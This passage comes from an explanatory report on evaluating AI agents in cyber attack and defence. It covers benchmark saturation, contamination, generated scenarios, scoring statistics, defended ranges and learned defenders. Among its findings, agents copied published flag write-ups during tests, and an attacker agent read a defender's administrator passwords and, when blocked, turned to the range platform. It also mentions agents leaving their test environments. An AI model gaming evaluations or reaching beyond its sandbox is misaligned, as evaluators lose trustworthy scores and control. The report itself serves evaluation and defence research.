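In February, Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish the strongest models. Mythos Preview then solved all 35 tasks in all ten attempts. For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic highlights other tests, including ExploitGym and one based on flaws in the Firefox browser.

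The scores have clearly risen, but they are not fully comparable, even though the suite is fixed. The table's two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ by 14 points, probably because the two testers used different agent software, limits and subsets of tasks. In 2024, agents had one attempt of at most 15 steps and could produce only a limited amount of text at each step. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from better tools and looser limits.

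Anthropic also changed its grading after finding that it had marked some correct answers as wrong. Its April figures are 89 per cent for Opus 4.5, up from 79, and 100 per cent for Opus 4.6, up from 93, although they also leave out two more tasks.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, citing CAIBench, report that solve rates on capture-the-flag benchmarks rose from 6 per cent to over 75 per cent within twenty months. But CAIBench's main results compare models at a single point in time, and the 75 per cent in its capture-the-flag results is Sonnet 4.5's score on 23 basic exercises, so the reported rise may combine different sets of tasks. Cybench's rise from 17.5 to 100 per cent, also over about twenty months, is clearer evidence of the same trend.

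### Skill, memory and copied answers

A score can rise because agents have become more capable, because the model saw the tasks in training, or because the agent looked up the answers during the run.

The best evidence of real improvement comes from tasks whose solutions nobody had published. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that CAI, an agent from the company Alias Robotics, came first in two live competitions in 2025 and reached solve rates of 91 per cent, though these are the makers' own figures. Organisers normally write new tasks for a competition, so an agent can't have memorised them, although new tasks often resemble old ones.

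Outside testers also gave an early version of Mythos Preview a private simulation of a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more to complete. The model was the first to complete it, but failed on another range that simulated industrial equipment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the model's abilities, and that some said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on various cyber benchmarks. That would make Mythos Preview less exceptional, but it wouldn't be evidence against a general improvement in AI models.

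Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test. Zhang and colleagues chose recent tasks to limit this risk. Nearly half came out after December 2023, by which time the training data had ended for every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Almost all the tasks the other models solved came out after those models' cutoffs, so memorization can't explain much of their success.

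That protection ended as newer models came out, because their training data may include the tasks and published explanations of how to solve them. The 2026 scores don't show how much the models relied on memory, but earlier evidence suggests that the effect can be large. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of another contest, run by New York University students, in which a Claude 3 model beat the median human score in the 2022 finals. It scored zero on the 2023 finals, which were newer than its training data. The 2023 tasks may also have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

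An agent can also find a write-up during a test. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested agents on Dante, a commercial range with 15 machines and 27 flags. A team of Opus 4.6 agents captured 19 flags, the highest count in the experiment. The researchers later found that the agents had retrieved published write-ups, and could verify only 14 of the flags as legitimate. A single Opus 4.6 agent had also captured 14, so the team's apparent advantage disappeared.

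Internet access made little difference in the first Cybench tests. With three attempts per task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved eight tasks with web search and seven without, while GPT-4o solved six with it and seven without. The Dante result shows why a test once safe to run with an open internet connection may need a closed one for a newer agent.

Closing the network stops an agent from looking up answers, but the agent can still use answers the model has memorized. Changing the task can help with both problems. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on browser software, the checker replays the agent's solution with several random arrangements of the program's memory. According to Anthropic, a solution that relies on a copied memory address therefore fails. A separate scan of the transcripts checks for other kinds of cheating.

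An agent can also find answers left over from an earlier test. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model saved time and money by building on progress that another model had left on the target. Resetting the environment between tests prevents this. RAND also recommends moving from passive targets to environments with active defenders.

### How a generator builds a scenario

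New scenarios can replace a worn-out test suite, but writing them by hand is slow. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that experts needed up to 30 person-months to create two attack paths (the chains of steps that lead an intruder to the goal) for a three-day exercise in Singapore. Their system uses language models to find and test the steps, which reduced the work to days.

To build a hypothetical generator of small company networks, a designer first chooses what can vary: three network layouts, four sets of services, five weaknesses, four possible locations for a useful password, and three goals. This gives 3 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 720 combinations. That number overstates the variety, because an agent that can exploit all five weaknesses has already mastered much of the test.

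The generator then uses a seed to draw one value for each of these. Seed 17 might give two subnets, a web server and a file server, an outdated web application, a password in a settings file, and salary records as the goal. Some combinations make no sense, such as a web application flaw on a network with no web application, so the generator has to rule them out or draw again.

Next, it builds the machines from pinned images, places a new flag and records every choice. Because each build gets a new flag, flags from earlier builds don't work. The record must stay outside the sandbox because it contains the answers.

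The scenario may still be impossible to solve. A first check models it as a graph and looks for a chain of attack steps from the starting position to the goal. If one exists, the scenario is solvable in theory. AEGIS defines the attacker's position as the set of machines it can access, with ordinary or administrator rights on each. Every step requires certain access and a network connection, and adds new access if it succeeds. For seed 17, the chain runs from the outside machine to the web server, then to the password, the file server and the salary records. A firewall rule that blocks traffic between the two servers could break this chain.

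An attack path that works in theory can fail on real machines because of a software version or a setting, so AEGIS tries each step separately on its real target before using it in a path. The attacking machine is in the same part of the network as the target, so a firewall can't cause a failure. The agent has to create a file in a particular place on the target, and other software checks that the file is there, because Tung and colleagues don't trust a language model to judge its own success. AEGIS then searches for a complete path by carrying out the steps.

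The designer should also look for unintended shortcuts. If the random draw puts an administrator's password on the first machine, an agent might reach the goal in one step. The scenario would pass a solvability test but measure very little of the agent's ability.

The difficulty of a new scenario is harder to calibrate, because no human teams have competed on it and it has no first solve time. Experts can estimate the difficulty instead. For its own tests, Anthropic uses a scale called SOLVE to score tasks from 0 to 10, based on how hard it is to understand the code, find the flaw and exploit it, and how much specialist knowledge this takes. Anthropic estimates, very roughly, that a person would need less than an hour and a half for tasks scored below 4, and more than four hours for those scored from 7 to 8.9.

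Another method is to run a few reference agents and sort the scenarios by success rate, but the ranking then depends on the agents, because removing one agent's best route can make the task easier for another. When Anthropic removed the two flaws that Mythos Preview exploited most often from its Firefox test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 unexpectedly did better. Anthropic tentatively suggests that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two flaws as promising but couldn't exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone.

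Finally, the designer holds back some scenarios for testing. Oesch and colleagues note that many learned agents are tested in the environment where they trained, and compare this to testing an ordinary machine-learning model on its training data. Testing on held-back seeds shows whether an agent can cope with new combinations of familiar parts. Testing it on something less familiar requires holding back a whole layout or type of weakness. If developers adjust their agent in response to the held-back scores, those scenarios gradually become part of its training.

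### Published ways of making new tasks

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise four of the proposed ways to produce new tasks. ALPACA, by Eckroth and colleagues, generates network layouts by applying rules. Honarvar and colleagues turn one task into a family of tasks by making changes that preserve its meaning. ARCeR, by Lupinacci and colleagues, turns a written description into the configuration of a range, using a language model that looks up information. CTFusion takes its tasks from live competitions.

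| Approach | What is new | What an evaluator still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| ALPACA | The network's layout | That a path to the goal exists |
| Task families | The surface of the task | That the change leaves the flaw and its solution intact |
| ARCeR | Whatever the description asks for | That the range works and matches the description |
| CTFusion | The whole task | How hard this competition was compared with the last |

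Task families, which are sets of equivalent versions of one task, are best suited to detecting whether an agent has memorised a task. A new version might rename parts of a program or rearrange its code while leaving the flaw in place. If an agent solves the original but fails on several equivalent versions, it probably relied on remembered details. The versions should also be similar in difficulty, which makes scores easier to compare. But because they all test the same skill, they provide little evidence of whether the agent can find a different kind of flaw.

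ALPACA's approach suits tests of whole networks, where an agent has to find a route between machines. Its scenarios can differ in ways that matter to an attacker, but only within its rules. Generating scenarios from written descriptions is more flexible and needs less programming, which could help an evaluator who needs a hospital network for one test and a factory network for the next. But the language model can produce a scenario that doesn't match the description or settings that don't work, so the building and checking steps matter more.

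Live competitions protect best against contamination, and their human teams provide a comparison for the agents. However, nobody can enter the same event a year later under the same conditions. Participants may also publish write-ups afterwards, which exposes the tasks to contamination, as with any other fixed suite.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Cyber* extends the Inspect framework with a standard way to define a cyber test, using one configuration file for the evaluation and another for the machines and networks it needs. The Institute has used it for simple capture-the-flag tasks and for ranges that imitate company networks and critical infrastructure.

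An evaluator can define several variants of one evaluation, for example by changing the agent's prompt, tools or permissions. Suppose the prompt includes the name of the vulnerable server in one variant and only the goal in another. If an agent succeeds in 80 per cent of runs on the first and 30 per cent on the second, most of its difficulty lies in finding the weakness. Both variants can use the same machines, which leaves fewer other explanations for the gap.

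Inspect Cyber also encourages evaluators to verify that each evaluation is solvable. Cybench's method of running a known solution from start to finish would work here too. Repeating this check for every variant is useful because removing a tool to make a task harder may also remove the only way to solve it.

### The price of generation

Fixed suites also contain errors, but many people use the same tasks and eventually find them. A generator can produce a new error with every seed. If 5 per cent of its scenarios are unsolvable, a perfect agent scores 95 per cent, and the same agent scores 90 per cent on a batch with twice as many unsolvable scenarios. Unsolvable tasks are also a safety problem, because the agents that left their test environments in 2026 had often got stuck.

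Keeping only the scenarios that a reference agent can solve removes the broken ones, but it also removes every scenario that is too hard for that agent. The suite will then saturate as soon as a slightly better agent arrives. The evidence that a scenario is solvable should therefore come from a known path to the goal, even if no current agent can find it.

Scenarios that pass every check still differ in difficulty. One team may draw more easy scenarios than another, so its agent can score higher without being better. Adding scenarios reduces this effect, but repeating the same ones doesn't.

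### More scenarios or more repeats

Suppose that a generator produces equal numbers of easy and hard scenarios. An attacking agent succeeds in 80 per cent of its runs on an easy scenario and 20 per cent on a hard one, so its true average is 50 per cent. The success rate of each scenario is 0.3 away from this average, and the variance between scenarios is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance between runs of the same scenario is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both kinds. With n scenarios and m runs of each, the standard error of the agent's average score is

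√(0.09 ÷ n + 0.16 ÷ (n × m))

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10.3 points |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 9.9 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |

Doubling the repeats barely reduces the error, because the first term under the root stays the same. With ten scenarios, the error cannot fall below 9.5 points, however many runs are made. Spreading the original 100 runs over 100 scenarios halves the error without adding any runs.

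Spreading episodes over more scenarios helps less when most of the variation is between runs of the same scenario. For KEEP, the CAGE 4 defender, about 89 per cent of the variance was within scenarios. By the same formula, 100 episodes would give an error of 8.9 points on that contest's scale if spread over ten scenarios, and 6.3 points if each ran in a different scenario.

Repeats become more attractive if scenarios are expensive to build. The most economical number of runs per scenario is

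m = √((cost of a scenario ÷ cost of a run) × (variance between runs ÷ variance between scenarios))

If building and checking a scenario costs as much as 20 runs, the example gives √(20 × 0.16 ÷ 0.09) ≈ 6 runs per scenario. A budget equal to the cost of 520 runs then covers 20 scenarios with six runs each, and the error is 7.6 points. With one run per scenario, the same budget covers 24 scenarios, and the error is 10.2 points.

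These figures apply when the evaluator wants to know how the agent would do on any scenario from the generator. If the evaluator only wants to know how well it does on ten particular scenarios, their differences in difficulty no longer count as error. Ten runs of each scenario then give a standard error of 4 points, and more runs reduce it. A precise score on a fixed suite can therefore still predict performance on other scenarios poorly.

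### Publishing seeds and versions

Two teams can compare their agents more precisely by testing them on the same scenarios. If each team uses ten scenarios of its own, with ten runs of each, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.0106), or 14.6 points. If they share the scenarios, and the hard ones are harder by the same amount for both agents, the differences in difficulty cancel and the standard error falls to √(2 × 0.0016), or 5.7 points. Real agents don't find exactly the same things difficult, so the true figure would lie between the two.

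A second team can rebuild the first team's scenarios from published seeds only if it uses the same generator version and settings. If the designer adds a sixth weakness to the list, seed 17 may produce a different network. The build must also use the same pinned images, or an update could repair the flaw that the agent is meant to find. A published score should come with the seeds, the settings, the generator's version and fingerprints of the images.

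When the generator changes, the evaluator can run an unchanged reference agent on scenarios from both versions. If its score falls from 50 to 44 per cent, for example, the new scenarios are probably harder, provided there were enough of them to rule out chance. The evaluator can then compare other agents' old and new scores, but with more caution, because the change may not affect every agent equally.

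Once the seeds are public, however, the scenarios are a fixed suite again, and developers can train on them. An evaluator can publish one batch for practice and comparison and keep another secret for testing. If the evaluator publishes a digital fingerprint of the secret seeds before the test, and the seeds themselves after retiring the batch, outsiders can confirm that it didn't choose them to suit the results. The secret seeds need to be long random numbers, because anyone could find a short one by trying every possibility against the fingerprint.

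## Environments in which attacker and defender both act

In most fixed suites and generated scenarios, nothing on the network works against the attacking agent. UK AISI acknowledged in 2026 that its cyber ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. The Decoder reports in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* that a version of Claude Mythos has since completed both of the Institute's ranges, and that the Institute is building harder tests with active defences.

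A defender changes the network even when the attacker does nothing. A password that worked ten minutes earlier may fail, and a server may become unreachable while the attacker is still examining it. The attacker's failures are also harder to explain, because the attacker may have made a mistake or the defender may have just blocked its way in. The evaluator needs logs from both sides to tell which happened.

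A defender's score also depends on the attacker. Rice and colleagues ran one learned defender, H-MARL Expert, against two attackers on the same seeds. It scored −136 against CAGE 4's standard attacker and −843 against Wrecker.

Existing protection can greatly reduce an attacker's success even without a defending agent. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether an agent that has broken into a system can keep its access. With three attempts per task, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 52 of 128 tasks when the system's built-in security controls were off, and on 17 when they were on. An experiment on active defence therefore has to separate the defender's effect from that of the protection already in place.

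### The Dynamic Cyber Ranges experiments

In April 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the same attacking agent with and without a defending agent. Claude Opus 4.6 controlled the attacker in every defended run. The defender used either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on an organisation's own computers. The defender read logs and network traffic, and could add firewall rules, stop programs, change passwords, isolate machines or set up decoys.

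The study used three tiers of infrastructure. The first was two commercial practice labs from Hack The Box (Dante and a smaller lab), which don't allow outsiders to install a defender. Opus 4.5 captured all five flags in the smaller lab in 77 minutes. The second was MHBench, with eight networks of 2 to 30 machines. When the networks had no defender, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of the 164 flags (41 per cent) and alias2-mini captured none. The third was two private exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies military and government ranges.

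On two of the MHBench networks, the researchers tried three ways of placing the defender:

- **Chokepoint:** one defender on a single machine that lies on an important route through the network.
- **Per machine:** a separate defender on every machine, with no coordination between them.
- **Host manager:** one defender with full control of every machine.

| Flags the attacker captured | 6 machines | 30 machines |
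|---|---|---|
| No defender | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| Chokepoint | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine and model |
| Per machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| Host manager | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The chokepoint defenders achieved little because the attacker had other ways in. The small network had two equally vulnerable web servers, so the attacker used the undefended one. The large network had ten such servers. With Opus 4.6 defending the large network, the central host manager achieved the same result as the 30 separate defenders, but cost $1.31 per session instead of $63.

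In the best results, the share of flags captured fell from 100 per cent to 0 on the small network and from 67 per cent to 0 on the large one, where the undefended attacker had captured only 20 of the 30 flags. The paper describes both as a fall from 100 per cent. It also reports that the chokepoint defenders on the large network protected 30 to 40 per cent of the flags, although a third of the flags there had stayed safe with no defender.

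A more serious problem is that the defenders protected the large network by blocking traffic by default on every machine, which made every server unreachable. Their instructions had told them to keep services running, but they were scored only on flags. Switching off all 30 machines would have earned the same perfect score, but a zero under the Cyber Grand Challenge's formula.

The attackers and defenders also competed less in these sessions than the word "dynamic" suggests. On the small network, the defenders finished their initial hardening (changes that make machines harder to break into) within 15 minutes. With no defender present, the attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag there. The zeros are therefore better evidence that a model can secure a network quickly than that it can respond to an intruder.

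### The two private exercises

One of the two CYBER RANGES exercises imitated a technology company's network, and the other linked a healthcare provider and a government agency. A machine counts as lost if the attacker gains full control of it.

| Exercise | Defender | Duration | Machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
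| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None | About 48 h over several sessions | 16, including some outside the original 15 |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

The paper reports that the Opus defender reduced the number of compromised machines on the company network by 45 per cent, from 11 to 6. But the first undefended session also ended at 6, after some workstations crashed, so the count alone is weak evidence that the defender helped. The attack also took almost three times as long as in the better undefended session, which is stronger evidence. However, the attacker still gained control of the system that manages the company's accounts. The defender had changed the company's passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring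 software, where the attacker found one of the new passwords.

The smaller model noticed the attacker on this network after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus. It also removed malware left by an earlier intrusion. But it changed none of the company's passwords, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 machines, the same as in the better undefended session, so early detection did not change the outcome.

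In the exercise with two organisations, the Opus defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The alias2-mini defender never detected the attack and put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the network's firewalls. The attacker still gained nothing, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts. These protections may also explain some of the Opus defender's success.

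The attacker also took far longer to compromise the 16 machines in the undefended sessions than either defended run lasted. The first undefended session, in which the attacker compromised only three machines in 4 hours and 10 minutes, is a fairer comparison for the alias2-mini run.

### How far the results can be trusted

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report one session for each combination of network, placement and defending model. They acknowledge that defences vary between runs and that a proper assessment needs statistics. If an attacker fails in a single run, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on its success rate is still 95 per cent. Bringing that limit below 10 per cent would take 29 failures in a row, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. Nyberg and colleagues, by comparison, ran about 30 episodes per type of defender.

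The MHBench zeros are stronger evidence together than separately. The per-machine and host-manager defences held in all eight sessions, across two networks and two models. If these counted as eight repeats of one test, the upper confidence limit on the attacker's success rate would fall to about 31 per cent. The chance of a different outcome may be even lower where the defenders had blocked all traffic, but those sessions are weak evidence about a network that has to stay open.

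According to the paper's summary, defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 per cent, but that range omits the less successful defences. The attacker captured 67 per cent of the flags on the small network against a chokepoint defender, and took 85 per cent of the company's machines when alias2-mini was defending.

The defenders also had large advantages. In the private exercises, they received a description of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring system, and they started 30 minutes before the attacker. The attacker knew only its entry points. Real defenders know their own networks, so this is a reasonable test of a well-prepared defence, but it doesn't show how well the agent would cope if it were deployed during an intrusion. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so the authors think their results probably overestimate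 how well the defenders detect attacks.

A third condition, in which the defender hardens the network during its head start and then stops, would help to separate these influences. Any further improvement when the defender stays active would come from its responses to the attack.

All nine authors are affiliated with Alias Robotics, whose agent software the study uses, or with CYBER RANGES, which supplied the private exercises. The paper declares no competing interests, but both companies could benefit from its conclusions that static ranges are becoming less useful and that a small, privately hosted model can be a competent defender. However, the paper also describes that model's failures in detail. Others can repeat the MHBench experiments because the platform is open source, but the private exercises are harder to check.

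The study also showed that two opposing agents need isolation from each other. In one trial, they shared a management computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. Some attackers that couldn't reach their targets turned to the platform running the range or to the defender's machine. The researchers moved the agents to separate machines and put limits in the attacker's instructions. The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that such limits need to be backed by network controls.

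### Contests in which each side attacks and defends

In an attack-and-defence contest, both teams start with identical copies of a vulnerable system, and each has to protect its own copy while breaking into the other's. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 such contests on a Hack The Box platform. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4, and each contest lasted 15 minutes.

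| Outcome | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Repaired a flaw and kept all services available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Also kept the opponent out throughout | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence looks significantly better than attack if a single repair counts as success, but the difference is not significant under either of the stricter definitions. One of these also requires the services to keep working, which removes the advantage because the defenders often damaged other settings while repairing a flaw.

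That doesn't show that attack and defence are equally strong. For repairs that kept services available, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 22-point lead for the attackers to a 14-point lead for the defenders. The definitions also measure different things. An attacker has to find a way into someone else's machine, while a defender gets full access to its own. A defender may also succeed only because the attacker never found the flaw.

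Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, and only three of the 11 wins came from capturing flags. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found similarly few successful attacks in 20-minute contests between different models. The short matches may have favoured defence, since a repair can take one step but an intrusion usually takes several. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the contests were not fully autonomous. Hack The Box closed the platform in June 2025, so nobody can now repeat the matches under the same conditions.

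CyberArena is a larger contest with newer models. Its 12 agents played 466 valid matches of three 20-minute rounds, according to *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Repairs carried over between rounds, but each round had new flags. The score gave equal weight to capturing flags, protecting flags and keeping services working. Separate software tested the normal functions of each service, so a defender lost points if it blocked all traffic.

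GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 had all solved the same 30 tasks without a defender. In the third round of the contests, against defenders, they captured the flags on those tasks 52, 37 and 35 per cent of the time, respectively. Adding defenders therefore exposed differences between the models that the undefended tasks had not shown.

Speed was important. In the first round, GPT-5.6 Sol installed its first repair after a median of 2.3 minutes, while the medians for the other agents ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. In one match, Opus 4.8 found the same flaw as GPT-5.6 Sol, plus two variants, but waited until the nineteenth minute to install all three repairs together, by which time it had lost the flag. A static test of finding and repairing flaws might have rated Opus 4.8 higher.

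### Why one score cannot rank agents

A hypothetical example with three attackers and two defenders shows how rankings depend on the opponent. Each percentage is the share of runs in which the attacker reaches its goal.

| Attacker | No defender | Defender P, which repairs flaws quickly | Defender Q, which changes passwords often | Average of P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, relies on software flaws | 90% | 20% | 70% | 45% |
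| B, relies on stolen passwords | 80% | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| C, uses both | 70% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Attacker A does best of the three on an undefended network and against defender Q, but worst against defender P. Attacker B does best against P and worst against Q. These differences would remain even if the evaluator ran each pairing thousands of times.

The average depends on which opponents take part, so averaging doesn't solve the problem. With one P and one Q, A and C tie for first. If three of every four defenders resemble P, the averages become 32.5 per cent for A, 47.5 for B and 45 for C, and B comes first. A developer could improve B's position by entering several near-copies of P.

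The defenders are just as hard to rank. Across the three attackers, P and Q each allow about 42 per cent of attacks to succeed. But an organisation mainly worried about stolen passwords would do better with Q, which stops B in 90 per cent of runs, compared with 40 per cent for P.

Ratings such as Elo, which chess uses, adjust for the strength of each opponent but reduce each agent to one number. That number can't show that one agent wins more often than another against some opponents but less often against others. CyberArena's method estimates attack, defence and availability separately, and allows for skill with particular kinds of flaw. It ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first and Claude Opus 5 second, but a simpler rating method reversed them. In their eight direct matches, Opus 5 won three, lost two and drew three, which is too close to settle the order.

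A useful leaderboard would therefore publish the result of every pairing, with the number of runs and the exact version of each opponent. It could also give each agent's worst result. In the example, C never falls below 45 per cent, which might make it the most worrying attacker for someone who doesn't know which defender a network will have.

### Whether defended ranges stay difficult

*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range the UK AI Security Institute had built. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges can stay difficult without redesign, because a better model can improve the defender as well as the attacker.

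This works only if the two sides improve at about the same rate. Suppose that the attacker's chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − d))

where a is its attacking skill and d is the defender's skill. If both start at the same level, p is 50 per cent. It stays there if both gain one point with each new generation of models. If defence gains only half a point, p rises to 88 per cent after four generations and 98 per cent after eight. The range still saturates, only more slowly.

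CyberArena offers some support for the argument, since agents that were better at attacking were usually better at defending too, with a correlation of 0.85. But a high correlation doesn't mean equal gains, because defence could improve half as fast as attack and the two would still be highly correlated.

The MHBench results are harder to reconcile with the argument. Opus 4.6 captured 67 flags as an attacker and alias2-mini captured none, yet they protected almost exactly the same number as defenders. The defender could block everything on these networks, so the result may not hold on other networks.

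A range can also become too hard to be useful. The six-machine network went from a test that the attacker always passed to one that it always failed, and neither version can distinguish between two strong attackers. An evaluator could set the difficulty between these extremes by reducing the defender's privileges, shortening its head start or penalising it for lost services. The evaluator would have to keep adjusting those settings as models improved, so the range would still need some redesign.

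Even if attack and defence improve equally, a constant score hides the progress of both. To find out whether a new model is more dangerous, an evaluator has to test it against an unchanged defender. That defender will eventually become too easy to beat, so the evaluator needs to add newer ones while keeping some of the old for comparison. Keeping an old defender is difficult when it depends on a hosted model that the provider may withdraw.

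### The proposed cyber autonomy arena

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University want to make such comparisons routine. Adiga argues in *Establishing Systems Level Competitive Leaderboards for Network Security* that isolated exercises leave out the interactions between machines, subnets and services that matter in a real intrusion. The project has produced a first leaderboard, and in some early results language-model defenders stopped language-model attackers.

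Singer, Adiga and colleagues (2026), in *The Cyber Autonomy Arena*, set out three requirements:

1. **Complete systems.** Designers should be able to build whole attackers and defenders with a choice of strategies, and not just components such as a scanner or a firewall. The team proposes a common set of building blocks for both sides.
2. **Many environments.** The same agent should work on different networks. The team proposes modular software that doesn't depend on the details of any one network.
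3. **Easier construction.** Building a realistic network takes a long time, so the team proposes a standard way to specify one.

MHBench, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit to a team that includes Singer, already provides some of this variety. It was the only benchmark for attacks across several machines that Tung and colleagues knew of, but it wasn't publicly available when they ran their tests.

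If any attacker can face any defender on any network, an evaluator can test every pairing, but the number of runs grows quickly. Twelve attackers and twelve defenders make 144 pairings. With three networks and 30 runs of each combination, the evaluator needs 12,960 runs. At an hour each, these would take almost a year and a half if run one after another. CyberArena used far fewer matches because it chose those expected to provide the most information and tested both agents in both roles in each match. It used 466 matches, or about seven for each pair of agents.

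## Connecting a learned defender to the network

A learned defender's policy takes in numbers and returns the number of an action. It can't read a log file or run a command, so other software has to connect it to the network. This software turns events into observations and chosen actions into commands. It also divides continuous activity into steps and expresses the result of each step as a reward. Hicks and colleagues consider the design of this connection a bigger obstacle than the learning algorithms. A mistake in it can produce a defender that scores well despite protecting the network poorly. It can also double a defender's recorded losses without any change in what happens to the network, as happened in the CAGE 4 audit.

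### What the defender observes

The full state of a network is too large for any algorithm to process, since a single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte. The designer has to select from it, and in a simulator it is easiest to copy facts straight from the state, such as whether the attacker controls a machine. Hicks and colleagues call these "magic" observations, because no real monitoring system could reliably supply them. A defender trained on them learns to act on certain knowledge, which the alerts on a real network don't provide. Designers can also give the defender too little information, such as one bit per machine, which may be less than a human analyst would have.

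The Swedish experiment instead derived attack steps from the alerts of real monitoring software. To measure the errors, Nyberg and colleagues ran the network without an attacker, so every reported attack step was false. On average, each attack step had a 1.7 per cent chance of being falsely reported in each 30-second interval, and a 3.3 per cent chance with simulated users present. At the higher rate, a two-hour run would produce about eight false reports per attack step.

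The best learned defender had trained with false and missing reports, each at a rate of 1 per cent. Training with these errors helped, even though the false-alert rate was more than three times as high when the defender was later run with users present. It chose to wait 94 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for an otherwise identical defender trained without errors.

A designer can measure the error rate instead of guessing it. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) presents a platform that builds a virtual copy of the target system, runs attacks in it and records the logs and alerts. The platform fits a statistical model to these records, uses the model as a simulator to train the defender, and then tests the defender in the virtual copy. If the defender does poorly, the cycle repeats with more data. On tasks such as deciding when to block traffic or recover a server, the learned defenders scored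 only slightly lower in the virtual copy than in the simulator, and clearly beat fixed rules. This is encouraging, but the simulator was built from the same virtual copy used for testing, and Hammar did not try the defenders on a working network.

A defender that receives realistic observations also needs memory. CAGE 4 reports an event only at the step when it happens, so some defenders keep a list of machines with alerts and remove a machine once they have tried to recover it. Rice and colleagues compared such a list with the true state. Against the standard attacker, the list contained 38 per cent of the defenders' machines. The attacker held 28.5 per cent of the listed machines, compared with roughly 21 per cent of all the defenders' machines, and almost half of the machines it held were not on the list. A defender with such a list must still mostly guess which machines are compromised,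 which is the hardest part of its job and one that an observation showing the true state would remove.

### What the defender can do

The designer also decides how finely to divide the defender's actions. Broad actions are easier to learn but may leave out choices that matter. The number of detailed actions grows with the network. The scheme that gives CAGE 2's defender 145 actions for 13 machines would give 409 for the 37 machines in the Swedish network and 11,002 for a network of 1,000.

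Nyberg and colleagues avoided this growth by having the policy choose a type of action and a target separately, and by offering only two commands besides waiting. Neither could be undone, because no command switched a machine back on or reconnected it. Suppose a false alert leads the defender to shut down the file server, which has an availability rating of 4, ten minutes into a run. The defender then loses 4 points on each of the remaining 220 steps, or 880 points in total. Four such mistakes would lose more points than letting the direct attack on the payroll machine finish, which lost 2,883 points on average.

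Some actions are impossible in the current state, such as restarting a service on a machine that is off. Hicks and colleagues recommend masking these actions, which means removing them from the policy's choices, so that the learner doesn't waste trials on them. A mask can also encode much of the defensive skill. HC-MARL, a learned defender for CAGE 4, uses a mask based on signs of compromise. Rice and colleagues report that when its developers removed the mask, its score fell from −146.2 to −388.5, which erased its lead over the defenders it was compared with.

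On real machines, a command can also fail to arrive. In the Swedish experiment, machines that the defender had disabled sometimes reappeared in later alerts, partly because some commands were lost. The scoring software counted a machine as disabled from the moment it sent the command, so the defender could be penalised for a shutdown that never happened.

### Turns and overlapping events

In most simulators, the network does not change while the policy chooses an action, and every action takes one turn. Real attackers, users and defenders act simultaneously, and their actions take different amounts of time.

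The order in which the attacker and defender move can greatly affect the defender's performance. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained and tested defenders in Yawning Titan with three different orders. With a typical detailed reward, defenders had an average of 5.7 compromised machines per step when the attacker always moved first, and 4.0 when the defender did. When the order varied, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row, the average rose to 13.2. Real attackers do not take turns, so a score from a simulator with a fixed order may overstate how well a defender would do against them.

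Long actions also complicate the reward. The standard treatment credits everything that happens during an action to the decision that started it. For an action lasting d steps, the reward is

R = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r_d

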